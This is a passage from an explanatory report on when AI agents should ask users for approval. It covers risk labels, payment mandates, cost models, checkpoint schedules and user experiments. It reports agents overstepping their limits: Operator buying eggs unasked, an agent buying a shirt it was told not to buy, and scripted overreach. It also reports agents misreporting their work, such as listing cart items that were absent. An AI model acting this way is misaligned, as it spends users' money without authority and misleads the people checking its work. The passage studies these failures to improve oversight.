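The schemes also sort actions by their consequences, not by whether the user requested them. Zheng and colleagues tell the models they test to judge each action without considering the wider task, so buying eggs is rated HIGH whether the user asked for eggs or only for their price. A gate based on these labels would have stopped Operator's egg purchase, but only because it stops every purchase. It would not have stopped a low-risk action that the user never requested, such as adding a second product to the cart.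 Magentic-UI's guard receives the task history, but none of its four questions is whether the user asked for the action.

### Should adding to a cart need approval?

There is a strong case for letting an agent add items to a cart without approval. The user can easily remove an item and pays nothing until checkout. If the payment prompt lists what is in the cart, as the one in ChatGPT Wallet does, the user can check everything at once. Asking about each item would mean 30 prompts for a 30-item grocery order, and the user would still have to approve the payment, because the delivery fee and total aren't known until checkout.

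This argument depends heavily on the payment prompt, so it is weaker wherever that prompt doesn't show the user what they need to see.

One such case is a subscription that the shop has selected in advance, such as an already ticked box for monthly delivery on a product page. If the agent adds the product to the cart without touching the box, it has taken no action on the subscription, so the schemes above, which all classify actions, don't cover it. If the payment prompt then shows only today's total, the user approves a recurring charge without knowing it.

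Peng and colleagues show an agent booking a flight from San Francisco to Austin using the page's default date, travel class and number of travellers, without consulting the user. They also interviewed four blind or low-vision people who had used an agent for everyday tasks. In 95% of the cases where a request left several valid options open, the participants had not realised it. A sighted person watching the screen would presumably notice more, but one who has walked away from the computer would not.

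That paper's remedy is to make defaults visible. The researchers instructed their agent, Morae, to describe any values the page has filled in and to ask for confirmation when the user's request doesn't cover them. For a subscription, this means asking about the pre-ticked box, which is more useful than asking whether to add the product. The payment prompt should also list recurring charges separately from the amount due today.

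Someone asked to approve a 40-line order will probably check only the total and a few of the lines, so the wrong size of nappies could easily get through. Forty separate prompts would be no better, since few people would read the thirtieth with care. A checkpoint before payment could show only the differences between the cart and the request, such as substitutions, changed quantities and items the user didn't ask for. This relies on the agent noticing its own mistakes, so the full list should still be available.

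In a few cases, adding an item to the cart has consequences. A ticket site may hold seats in the cart for a few minutes, which keeps other buyers from getting them. On a shared account, another member of the household might check out without noticing what the agent added. A "buy now" button can skip the cart, so the exemption must not cover every button on a product page.

For most purchases, agents should ask for approval at payment but not at the cart. Relying on one approval step may seem risky because Operator bought the eggs without asking, but Fowler objected only to the payment and would very likely have approved a prompt at the cart. Designers should focus on making sure agents always ask before paying and on improving what the payment prompt shows.

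### How reliably software applies the categories

Risk categories are useful only if software can tell which one an action belongs to. Zheng and colleagues tested this by giving models a web page and a proposed action and asking for the action's risk label. Without special training, the best model on average, GPT-4o, chose the right label 57.5% of the time. Most models identified fewer than 60% of the HIGH actions. In one set-up, the smaller GPT-4o-mini identified between 64% and 80% of them, depending on the test, but only 7% to 22% of the LOW actions, so it was not good at telling the levels apart. Models that reasoned at length before answering tended to be more accurate overall but to underestimate the risk of HIGH actions.

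Training a small open model on part of the dataset raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of HIGH actions it caught from 20% to 76%. It caught 90% of them on new websites of a kind it had seen in training, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had left out of the training data. Zheng and colleagues argue that catching even 95% would be unacceptable for financial transactions, because one risky action in 20 would get past the guard.

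All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score much better, but the kinds of error are still informative. In one case, a model labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH, though it only led to the next step of a booking. In another, a model overestimated the risk of ticking a box to acknowledge the privacy terms in a passport application. Both errors would cause needless prompts, and they show why intermediate steps are difficult to rate, since the wording on a button is often a poor guide to what it does.

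Yan's August 2026 test used a newer model and a somewhat different task. The model labelled tools based on their names, descriptions and the inputs they accept. The labels covered what each tool can do, such as read, delete, send or spend. They also covered whether it handles sensitive data and whether it can affect other people, money or the physical world.

Yan collected 538 tools and had three people label 120, many of them ambiguous or high-stakes. The three agreed closely, scoring 0.88 or 0.89 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement, so the categories were reasonably clear. Yan used 20 of the labeled tools to refine the model's instructions and kept the other 100 for the test.

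The model's full set of action labels exactly matched the human set for 69% of those 100 tools. The 90% agreement mentioned earlier covers only the main label. Many tools can do more than one thing, and if a tool can both edit and delete records but the model labels only the editing, a rule that forbids deletion will not apply to that tool.

Simpler methods did worse than the model. Across all 120 tools, including the 20 used to refine the model's instructions, the model matched the full set of labels 72.5% of the time. Searching for words such as "delete" in the name and description matched 43.3% of the time, and sorting tools by broad permissions to read, write or administer matched 16.7%.

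Yan then simulated a user who had set a category of action to "never". The software failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the needless interruptions to 7%. The improvement was small because the model's confidence scores were usually high, even when its labels were wrong, and only 3 of the 120 tools scored low enough to trigger a prompt. Yan also had the model label 10 difficult tools ten times each, and the action labels for five of them changed between runs.

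These results come from a deliberately hard set, so the error rate for everyday tools is probably lower. But Yan did not test descriptions written to mislead the model. The model also labeled each tool by what it can do in general, without seeing what the agent was about to do with it, so a tool that can delete a file gets the same label whether the agent is deleting a duplicate or a thesis. Yan concludes that the software is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

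Payments are easier to protect because all the money has to pass through a card or a payment service. A check placed there works even if the agent misidentifies what it is clicking, so the software doesn't have to recognise every button that might spend money.

### Payment limits set in advance

A gate at the point of payment can also enforce a decision the user made earlier. Google's Agent Payments Protocol gives agents, shops and payment companies a shared way to show what a user has authorised. It records authorisations in "mandates", which can contain limits the user approved before the agent started. The agent can then buy within those limits while the user is away.

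In Fowler's case, a mandate might allow the agent to buy one dozen eggs for no more than $15, including delivery. If the shop or the payment service checked that limit, it would reject the $31.43 order. If Fowler had only wanted to compare prices, the agent would have no authority to buy anything. Such a mandate resembles a standing rule but can apply to a single task. Most importantly, a company other than the agent's maker can check it.

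The user has to choose the limits well, though. A limit slightly too low to cover delivery will stop a purchase the user wanted, and a generous one leaves room for overreach. KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* describes a simpler version, where Walmart gives Muse its own profile and the user sets a spending limit. This cap cannot detect overreach, but it limits the damage if Meta's own prompt before a purchase fails.

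Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives an example of a problem the protocol leaves unresolved. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The agent's maker has a record of the instruction, the retailer has one of an order from the user's account, and the payment service has one of the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The user may have given the agent access to the account weeks earlier, so the retailer sees a valid authorisation and cannot know about the instruction not to buy.

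Google's protocol records the approved limits and the information each company received. But Luitel points out that it does not specify who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how to retrieve it later.

He proposes that the agent's maker turn each user request into explicit limits, which the user would approve before the agent starts. Every request the agent makes would then carry a reference number for the task, and the retailer would check the limits at checkout. The design is untested. It would also add an approval prompt to each task, and a user who approved the limits without reading them could authorise a purchase they meant to forbid.

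## A cost model of when to ask, and the experiment that tested it

Sorting actions by their consequences leaves out how often the agent is wrong and how much each prompt burdens the user. A payment counts as high risk whether one in ten of the agent's purchases is unwanted or one in ten thousand. Cost models weigh these factors against each other and can show whether a single action deserves a prompt, and where in a long task the user should stop and check the work.

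### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The basic model for deciding when to ask is much older than AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that worked alongside the Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

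The choice depended on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. If *w* is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

expected utility of acting = *w* × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *w*) × (value of acting when the user doesn't)

Asking and doing nothing have the same formula with their own pairs of values, and the software picks whichever option comes out highest. Horvitz puts values on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers below are illustrative:

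| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ask first | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Asking is slightly worse than acting when the user wanted the action, because it causes a delay, but much better when the user didn't. With these values, the software should do nothing if *w* is below about 8%, ask if it is between 8% and 94%, and act without asking above that. If a mistake does little harm, so that an unwanted action still has a value of 0.80, the upper threshold drops to 50%. The software should then act in many cases where it would otherwise have asked.

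The values also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse for someone concentrating on other work, so the software should be surer before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, which lowers the threshold for acting. People also wanted more time with a long message before accepting help with it, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages.

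LookOut's users could set the two thresholds themselves. This resembles choosing "never", "ask" or "allow" in a standing rule, except that the thresholds applied to LookOut's confidence rather than to a type of action. The program could also do less when its confidence was low. If it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user, much like an agent that fills a cart and leaves the payment to the user.

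### A rule for a single prompt

When LookOut guessed wrong, the user had to close a calendar window. An agent with a saved credit card can do more damage, and the user may approve a bad action without noticing that it is bad. A simple rule for when to ask can include both the possible damage and the chance that the user misses the error.

Let *p* be the chance that the action is unwanted, and *L* the loss if the agent carries it out. Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A prompt costs the user *c* in time and interruption. If the user notices an unwanted action with probability *d*, the loss still happens in the remaining cases, so the expected cost with a prompt is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Asking is cheaper when:

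*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the loss the prompt is expected to prevent. This is Horvitz's comparison between acting and asking, with the chance of noticing written out separately.

If a prompt takes ten seconds and the user values their time at $36 an hour, *c* is 10 cents. These figures and the others in the table are illustrative, although the $31 loss is roughly what Operator spent on eggs.

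| Action | Chance it is unwanted (*p*) | Chance the user notices (*d*) | Loss (*L*) | Expected saving | Worth a 10-cent prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | 5% | 80% | $0.20 | $0.008 | No |
| Pay | 2% | 80% | $31 | $0.50 | Yes |
| Pay, inattentive user | 2% | 10% | $31 | $0.06 | No |

Under the model, asking before adding each item to a cart isn't worthwhile, even though the agent is wrong more often at this step, because removing an item takes only a few seconds. Asking would be worthwhile only if the agent were wrong more than 62% of the time.

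In the last row, the payment is as dangerous as before, but the user now approves almost anything. Once *d* drops below about 16%, the prompt costs more than it saves. If *d* reaches zero, the prompt costs the user 10 cents and provides no protection. A user who doesn't read also clicks faster, which lowers *c* a little, but the agent still interrupts them and has to wait. The expected loss without a prompt is 62 cents whatever *d* is, so an inattentive user still needs protection, but of a kind that doesn't depend on their attention, such as a spending limit enforced by the payment service.

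Measuring how often people notice bad actions requires experiments. The rate depends partly on whether the approval prompt shows important details, such as a recurring charge.

The rule treats each prompt as separate, which is a serious gap. If 30 prompts about groceries make the user less attentive to the thirty-first, about payment, their total cost is more than 30 times 10 cents. Suppose *d* for the payment falls from 80% to 30%. The payment prompt's expected saving then falls from 50 cents to 19, and the lost 31 cents are a cost of the grocery prompts that the rule leaves out.

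How disruptive a prompt is also depends on what else is waiting for the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one user and each lack some information. It treats notifying the user, the time spent answering and the delay to the task as separate burdens. An agent can keep working while its question waits, so it may do better to ask early if it has other work to do.

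The agent can also look for the answer on its own. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the user's old emails, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then succeeds 25% of the time. If it fails, the answer is less likely to be in the emails, so a second search succeeds only 17% of the time. If that fails too, a third succeeds 10% of the time, and at some point asking the user is better than searching again.

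Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks questions by looking at each agent separately is always best, because answering one agent delays another. Their own method estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. These were requests for clarification, not approval, and an agent can't get authority to spend money by searching old emails. But delay matters for approval too. If a user comes back after an hour to find an agent stuck at an approval prompt, the lost hour may well matter more than the ten seconds it takes to read the prompt.

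Some agents already try to reduce that delay. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model can ask a question in the coding tool Codex while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, the model makes sensible assumptions where it can, but waits before making consequential decisions.

### How people find and fix an agent's mistakes

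In a task with many steps, one early mistake can ruin everything after it, and the rule for a single prompt doesn't cover how often the user should check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model to schedule these checks and tested it with people. The model does not decide whether the agent has the authority to take its next step.

The researchers first watched eight people use three real agents: Manus, ChatGPT agent and Browser Use. Each person had five tasks, including booking travel, filling a grocery cart with pizza ingredients, and turning invoices into a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants checked every step of the first task, then only the final result of the other four.

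Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One said the results were so far from what they wanted that the whole run was a waste of time. But another said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". ChatGPT agent let people take control at any moment, but six participants said this kind of control left them unsure when to look.

The agents' accounts of their work were often wrong. In the grocery task, the agent listed items that weren't in the final cart. In a travel task, the agent's log recorded a click on July 4, while the screenshot showed July 9. Someone checking an agent therefore needs to see the cart or booking page as well as the agent's description of it.

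Participants dealt with errors in a similar way across the different tasks and agents. They would:

1. **Confirm**, by comparing the result with what they had asked for.
2. **Diagnose**, by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one.
3. **Correct**, by telling the agent what to change.
4. **Redo**, by waiting while the agent repeated its work from that step onwards.

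In five of the 40 runs, participants failed to identify an error. Two of these were hotel bookings, where a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport wasn't clearly a mistake. The other three were in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where participants could see that the result was wrong but not where the first error occurred. They had expected the agent to correct itself.

### Working out the best checkpoints

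Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a formula for expected time. Suppose the user has already confirmed everything up to step *i*, and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish from there is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *confirm* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of *P*(first error at *m*) × [*diagnose* + *correct* + *redo* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

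*V* is the expected time to finish from a given step if the user follows the best schedule from then on. If there is no error, the user continues from step *j*. If the first error is at step *m*, the user inspects each step up to *m*, explains the correction, and waits while the agent repeats steps *m* to *j*. The user is then sure only of the steps before *m* and has to check the repeated steps, because they can fail again.

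The chance that all the steps are correct is the product of their individual accuracies. If each step is 90% accurate, two steps are both correct 81% of the time, and ten steps are all correct only 35% of the time.

The program works backwards from the last step, which has only one possible schedule because there is always a check at the end. It then moves back one step at a time, tries every possible next checkpoint, and keeps the fastest option. It has already calculated the times for the later parts of the task, so it doesn't have to work through every possible schedule. If the agent changes its plan after a mistake, the program can repeat the calculation for the remaining steps.

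### A two-step task by hand

Suppose a task has two steps, and confirming the work, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Correction can be left out because the user has to correct every error under either schedule. The agent's first attempt can also be left out because it takes the same time under both.

Take an accuracy of 90% per step, and start with the situation after the user has confirmed step one. Call the expected time from there *X*. The final check takes one unit. There is a 10% chance that step two is wrong, which costs one unit to diagnose and one to redo, and puts the user back where they were:

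*X* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *X*), so *X* = 1.33

Now suppose the user checks only at the end, with expected time *E*. If step one is wrong, the user inspects one step, the agent redoes both, and everything needs checking again. If only step two is wrong, the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes one:

*E* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *E*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so *E* = 1.88

Finally, suppose the user also checks after step one, with expected time *C*:

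*C* = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *C*), so *C* = 2.67

The extra check makes the task slower, because it takes a full unit every time and usually finds nothing. With less reliable agents or slower steps, the result reverses:

| Accuracy per step | Time to redo a step | Check only at the end | Also check after step one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | **1.88** | 2.67 |
| 50% | 1 | 8.5 | **8.0** |
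| 90% | 10 | 4.88 | **4.67** |

These figures are for a user who keeps to the same schedule after an error. The full model lets the user switch to the better one, which reduces 2.67 to 2.59 and 8.5 to 8.25, but the ranking of the schedules stays the same.

When all the times are equal, the extra check saves time only if the agent gets fewer than about 62% of its steps right. At 90% accuracy, it saves time only if redoing a step takes more than 8.1 times as long as checking. That can easily happen when the agent needs several minutes for a step the user can check at a glance.

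### The experiment with 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university and had them supervise a simulated agent. They prepared the agent's screens and errors in advance so that everyone faced the same problems. They copied the errors from failures they had seen in real agents. In the shopping task, for example, the agent failed to replace an item that was out of stock.

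The schedules came from these settings:

| Task | Steps | Accuracy per step | Time to redo a step | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 34% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 32% |
| Playing *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 31% |

The last column can be calculated from the accuracy and the number of steps. The researchers took the confirmation and diagnosis times from a pilot with ten people and adjusted these times during the study.

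Each participant did every type of task twice, once checking only at the end and once checking both at the model's checkpoints and at the end. The items or images differed between the two runs, but the error was in the same place. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and schedules, and gave each participant a seventh run with no error so that participants wouldn't always expect one.

The extra checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17.44% for shopping, 7.46% for image editing and 15.64% for the game. It also depended heavily on where the error was. The extra checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error was early and about 2% when it was in the middle. They added 4.5% when it was late, because the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little work left to redo.

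Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred checking only at the end, and two had no preference. One reason was that the checkpoints made diagnosis less confusing. One participant said that after checking only at the end, they didn't know which step to look at. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, since there was less new work to look over.

The evidence that the checkpoints saved time in this setting is good, because the same people tried both schedules and a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the study probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, for two reasons.

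All the runs in the main comparison contained an error. With the accuracy settings above, the agent should have completed about a third of its tasks without one. A fair estimate would include these error-free runs, in which extra checks can only take up time.

Participants also had nothing to do while the agent worked except watch a screen that showed it was working. This waiting made up 78% of the measured time, while checking took 13% and diagnosis 9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from waiting less while the agent redid its work. For someone who starts a task and goes to make dinner, saving 36 seconds of agent time matters very little, and being called back to the computer twice is a nuisance. In the survey, 77% disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their flow, but they had no other work to disrupt. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so the experiment didn't test whether people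 would still check carefully after weeks of use.

### Why the model checked the cart so often

Many participants thought the shopping task was trivial. One wanted frequent checks for "something elaborate like trip planning", but only a final check for adding groceries to a cart. The model, however, scheduled checks for shopping based on an assumed error rate of 12.5% per step, the highest of the three tasks. Participants were frustrated when the agent failed at something so simple.

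Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model's more frequent cart checks were right, though they accept that these may feel disruptive. People tend to underestimate how often an agent fails at easy tasks, but the participants had a good point about carts, because the model assumes that one mistake makes every later step wrong.

That assumption suits planning a trip, where choosing the wrong dates makes the flight, hotel and restaurant bookings wrong too. It fits a shopping list poorly, because if the agent picks the wrong stapler, the printer paper it adds next is still correct and the user only has to replace the stapler. In the experiment, though, marking a step as wrong made the agent repeat everything after it. Correcting a mistake in the first of eight shopping steps therefore meant 160 seconds of repeated work, most of which would be unnecessary in a real shop.

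Without this knock-on effect, a check in the middle of the list saves little work. The agent has to replace a wrong item no matter when the user finds it, and the user can find it by checking the full cart once before payment. Errors can still spread in some orders. An agent that starts with the wrong shop, delivery date or number of guests may get every item wrong, so a user might reasonably check those details early and the cart once at the end.

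The conflict is also partly about what kind of pause people had in mind. If an agent is wrong 12.5% of the time, the cart is worth checking, but a wrong item is so easy to remove that an approval prompt for each one isn't worthwhile.

### What the schedule leaves out

The model measures only time, so a mistake that takes 20 seconds to redo is a 20-second loss, whether the agent put the wrong soap in the cart or sent a private message to the wrong person. The model also always places the last check after the final step. If that step is a payment and the agent is reliable, the best schedule may be a single check after the money has been spent, which is also when Fowler learned about his egg order.

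Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding money, emotional costs and risk to the cost of redoing a step. They also suggest requiring checks at high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. To see the effect of adding money, suppose that in the two-step example step one is filling the cart and step two is paying. Only the cost of redoing step two affects whether the early check is worthwhile, because a mistake in step one means redoing that step under either schedule.

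If the agent is 99% accurate, a check before payment is worthwhile when reversing and repeating the payment would cost more than 98 times as much as the check, or $9.80 for a 10-cent check. The simpler asking rule gives almost the same threshold, $10, if there is a 1% chance of an unwanted payment and the user always notices it. So once the model includes money, it supports asking before most payments, even with a very accurate agent.

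Some actions, such as deleting a family's only photographs, cause a loss that no amount of money can repair. For these actions, requiring approval every time makes more sense than guessing a value for *L*.

The model also assumes that users always spot an error when they check (*d* = 100% in the asking rule), much as Wang and colleagues' model assumes that the user's answers are always correct. This assumption matters more in a long task than in a single prompt, because once a check finds no error, the scheduler treats every earlier step as correct. If the user misses a mistake at a checkpoint, any later diagnosis will start after the step that caused it.

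The experiment compared the model's schedule only with checking at the end, not with checkpoints before consequential actions, approval of a plan, or a simple rule such as checking halfway. The researchers did simulate schedules that placed checks at random, running each 5,000 times. Too few checks led to too much redone work, and too many took too much time. The model's schedule did only slightly better than the best random schedule, which had the same average number of checks, so getting roughly the right number of checks probably matters more than placing them precisely.

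### What more reliable agents change

The accuracy figures in the experiment came from agents of 2025 or earlier, when the best ones finished about 30% of the tasks in several tests. Agents have become much better since then. OSWorld is a test of 361 computer tasks, which the research group Epoch AI describes as simple but realistic. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists OpenAI's specialised computer-use model at about 31% in July 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August 2026.

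These are success rates for whole tasks, while the schedule depends on accuracy per step. If every task had ten equally difficult steps, a 31% success rate would mean about 89% accuracy per step, close to the settings in the experiment, and 86% would mean 98.5%. Real tasks vary in length, and agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, so this conversion is rough.

Zhou and colleagues calculated how the schedule of checks changes with the agent's accuracy in a 16-step image-editing task. If accuracy is 70% per step or lower, the user should check after nearly every step. The number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. So for short tasks, today's best agents need few checks during the work, and often none.

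OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and it grades each one at about 27 points on average, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, but this measure gives partial credit for unfinished work. Agents fully complete tasks much less often. AnotherWrapper, a site that collects published scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% in *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026).

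The two-step calculation also applies to a long task if each half is treated as one step. Suppose a 40-minute task succeeds 41.7% of the time. Each half then succeeds about 65% of the time and takes 20 minutes to redo. If checking and diagnosis take one minute each, supervising and repairing the work takes an average of 36 minutes with one check at the end and 26 minutes with a second check halfway. The halfway check saves time if it takes less than about 17 minutes.

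For a four-minute task with an 86% success rate, a halfway check is worthwhile by the same calculation only if the check takes less than about ten seconds. Checkpoints can still be useful with better agents, because people give those agents longer tasks, and a mistake in a longer task wastes more work.

An agent's accuracy can vary widely within one task. In *ShopGym* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 62.5% of long shopping tasks in simulated shops. On three real shops, it found the exact product every time but looked up shipping policies correctly only 11% of the time. An average would hide the step that most needs checking, but the scheduler can use a different accuracy for each step. In another simulation by Zhou and colleagues, it placed more checks around a group of steps likely to fail.

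The type of mistake matters too. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) measures missing items separately from unwanted ones, whereas a single success rate would combine them. A missing item requires another search, while an unwanted one costs money if nobody removes it before checkout.

Benchmarks may also poorly predict how an agent will perform on the shops a particular user visits. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that later studies on live websites found that agents completed far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested, partly because a website can block an agent or leave out information it needs. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark figures and updating them as the agent works. For example, a scheduler could start by treating the agent as if it had succeeded nine times and failed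 once, an accuracy of 90%. After 20 successes in a row, the estimate would be 29 out of 30, or 97%, and the scheduler would check less often.

For approval prompts, how often an agent does something the user didn't want matters more than how often it fails a task, because an agent that gives up halfway may have done no harm. In OpenAI's tests on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, it reports a bad-outcome rate of 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, against 22% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate is presumably much lower in ordinary use.

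As that rate falls, the rule justifies asking only about larger payments. If a prompt costs 10 cents and the user notices 80% of unwanted payments, a 2% error rate makes it worth asking about anything over $6.25. At 0.1%, the threshold is $125. But to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need records of about 3,000 payments without a single unwanted one. Few users will ever make that many purchases through an agent, so the estimate would have to come from many users' pooled records, and it could still be wrong for someone whose requests are unusual.

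## Experiments on whether approval stops unwanted actions

In the cost model, the value of a prompt depends on the chance that the user notices an unwanted action. In experiments, people refused such actions at rates from about one in seven to three in four. These rates depend a lot on what the prompt shows and whether people have any reason to expect a bad request.

### A simulated day with 18 actions

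Yan, who ran the test of tool labels described earlier, also ran a preregistered experiment, recording the planned analysis before collecting the data. The participants were US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through one day as it tidied an inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished the travel plans.

The assistant took up to 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, including any money, data or recipient involved.

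The analysis covered 113 people in three groups. The first group (34 people) had per-action approval and answered a prompt for each of the 18 actions. The second (44 people) had automated review. A model had compared each action with the user's task beforehand, and it let eight actions run and passed ten to the user. The third (35 people) wrote four standing rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, ran without a prompt because they fell outside these categories.

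| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the lowest blocking rate. After statistical adjustment, it was 20.1 percentage points lower than with per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the gap with per-action approval remained statistically significant.

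The automated review in this study could not block anything. It passed all seven overreach actions to the user, so every block in that group was a person's refusal. Comparing the first two groups therefore shows the effect of giving people 10 prompts instead of 18, and getting fewer prompts did not make them stricter.

When asked to approve each action, people allowed 94% of the actions their tasks required but only 40% of those that overreached.

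The standing rules saved little time on the first day. Setting them took about half a minute and answering the remaining prompts took about 98 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for approving everything. Yan could not rule out that the difference in total time was due to chance. But users write the rules only once, so they would save about 45 seconds on a similar second day.

### Which overreach people approved

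Approval rates differed greatly between actions. The last column covers only people whose rule for that type of action was "ask", because nobody else in that group got a prompt.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules, if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
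| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly about travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Nearly everyone approved the phone call, but the call is free and might help the trip, so approving it is hard to count as a failure of the approval gate. Excluding the call, people who were asked to approve each action let through about a third of the overreaching actions.

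Price made little difference in two of the three groups, which approved the lounge pass and the insurance at about the same rate even though the pass cost twice as much. Both sums were small, and a $250 upgrade might have got a different response. The public post had the fewest approvals in every group, which fits the evidence that people are wary of actions that reach others. Deleting the timesheet was just as final, but more people approved it, perhaps because they could not imagine needing the file again.

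People with standing rules approved reading private messages at more than twice the rate of people with per-action approval. This comparison is slightly skewed because people who had chosen "never" for private information did not get the prompt. But filtering out cautious people would not by itself have increased the total share of overreach that went through. That share was 60% with standing rules and 40% with per-action approval, counting everything the rules blocked or allowed automatically.

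### Why people chose "ask" and then said yes

Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories, so their rules did not allow or forbid any action in advance.

Choosing "ask" made sense in many cases because the categories were broad. A single spending rule covered both the ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they had not, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited the two purchases. Before writing the rules, people had judged two examples in each category. They gave the two examples different answers in 66 of the 140 cases, and in 53 of those they chose an "ask" rule.

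Breadth can't be the whole reason, though. Both actions that used private data were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking any wanted ones. People could not know this when they wrote the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Even those who had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice in the examples chose the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

The "ask" rules then produced 199 prompts about overreach, and people approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Protection was therefore weaker mostly because people approved the prompts.

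The experiment cannot show why the people who wrote rules were less strict. Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because they answered about 11 prompts each, while the stricter group answered 18. One untested possibility is that people who had just written rules felt protected by them and assumed that any request they saw had already been screened.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan defined overreach by the tasks in the script, not by what each participant wanted. Someone who agreed to the $12 insurance may have liked the suggestion, in which case the gate worked as it should. The blocking rate therefore doesn't measure how many errors people noticed.

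In 56 cases, someone with standing rules was asked to approve a kind of action they had earlier said an assistant should never take. They approved it 24 times. These approvals are better candidates for mistakes, but even they may not be mistakes, because a person can change their mind when they see a concrete proposal.

Participants' sense of control was a poor guide to how much the assistant did without being asked to. All three groups reported feeling in control, and Yan found no reliable difference between standing rules and either alternative in ratings of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding or willingness to use the design. Yet people with standing rules let through an average of 4.2 of the seven overreach actions, compared with 2.8 under per-action approval.

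### How far the simulated day can be trusted

The study's largest weakness is that participants had nothing of their own at stake. They earned $10 for a session of about 11 minutes, and the money, messages and files belonged to a fictional user. People may be more careful with their own bank account, or less careful after months with an assistant they like. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the study cannot separate the effect of writing rules from that of deciding at a different time.

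Another concern is that Yan did not assign everyone to groups at random. The standing-rules group was small after the random assignment, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone, and only 16 of its 35 members had been randomly assigned. The extra recruitment does not explain the result, because without those recruits the group was even further below the others, by 25 points for per-action approval and 19 points for automated review.

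The study also had no ethics review, because Yan worked without an institution that could provide one. This does not affect the numbers, and the risk to participants was low, since they gave consent and the simulation did not touch real accounts.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

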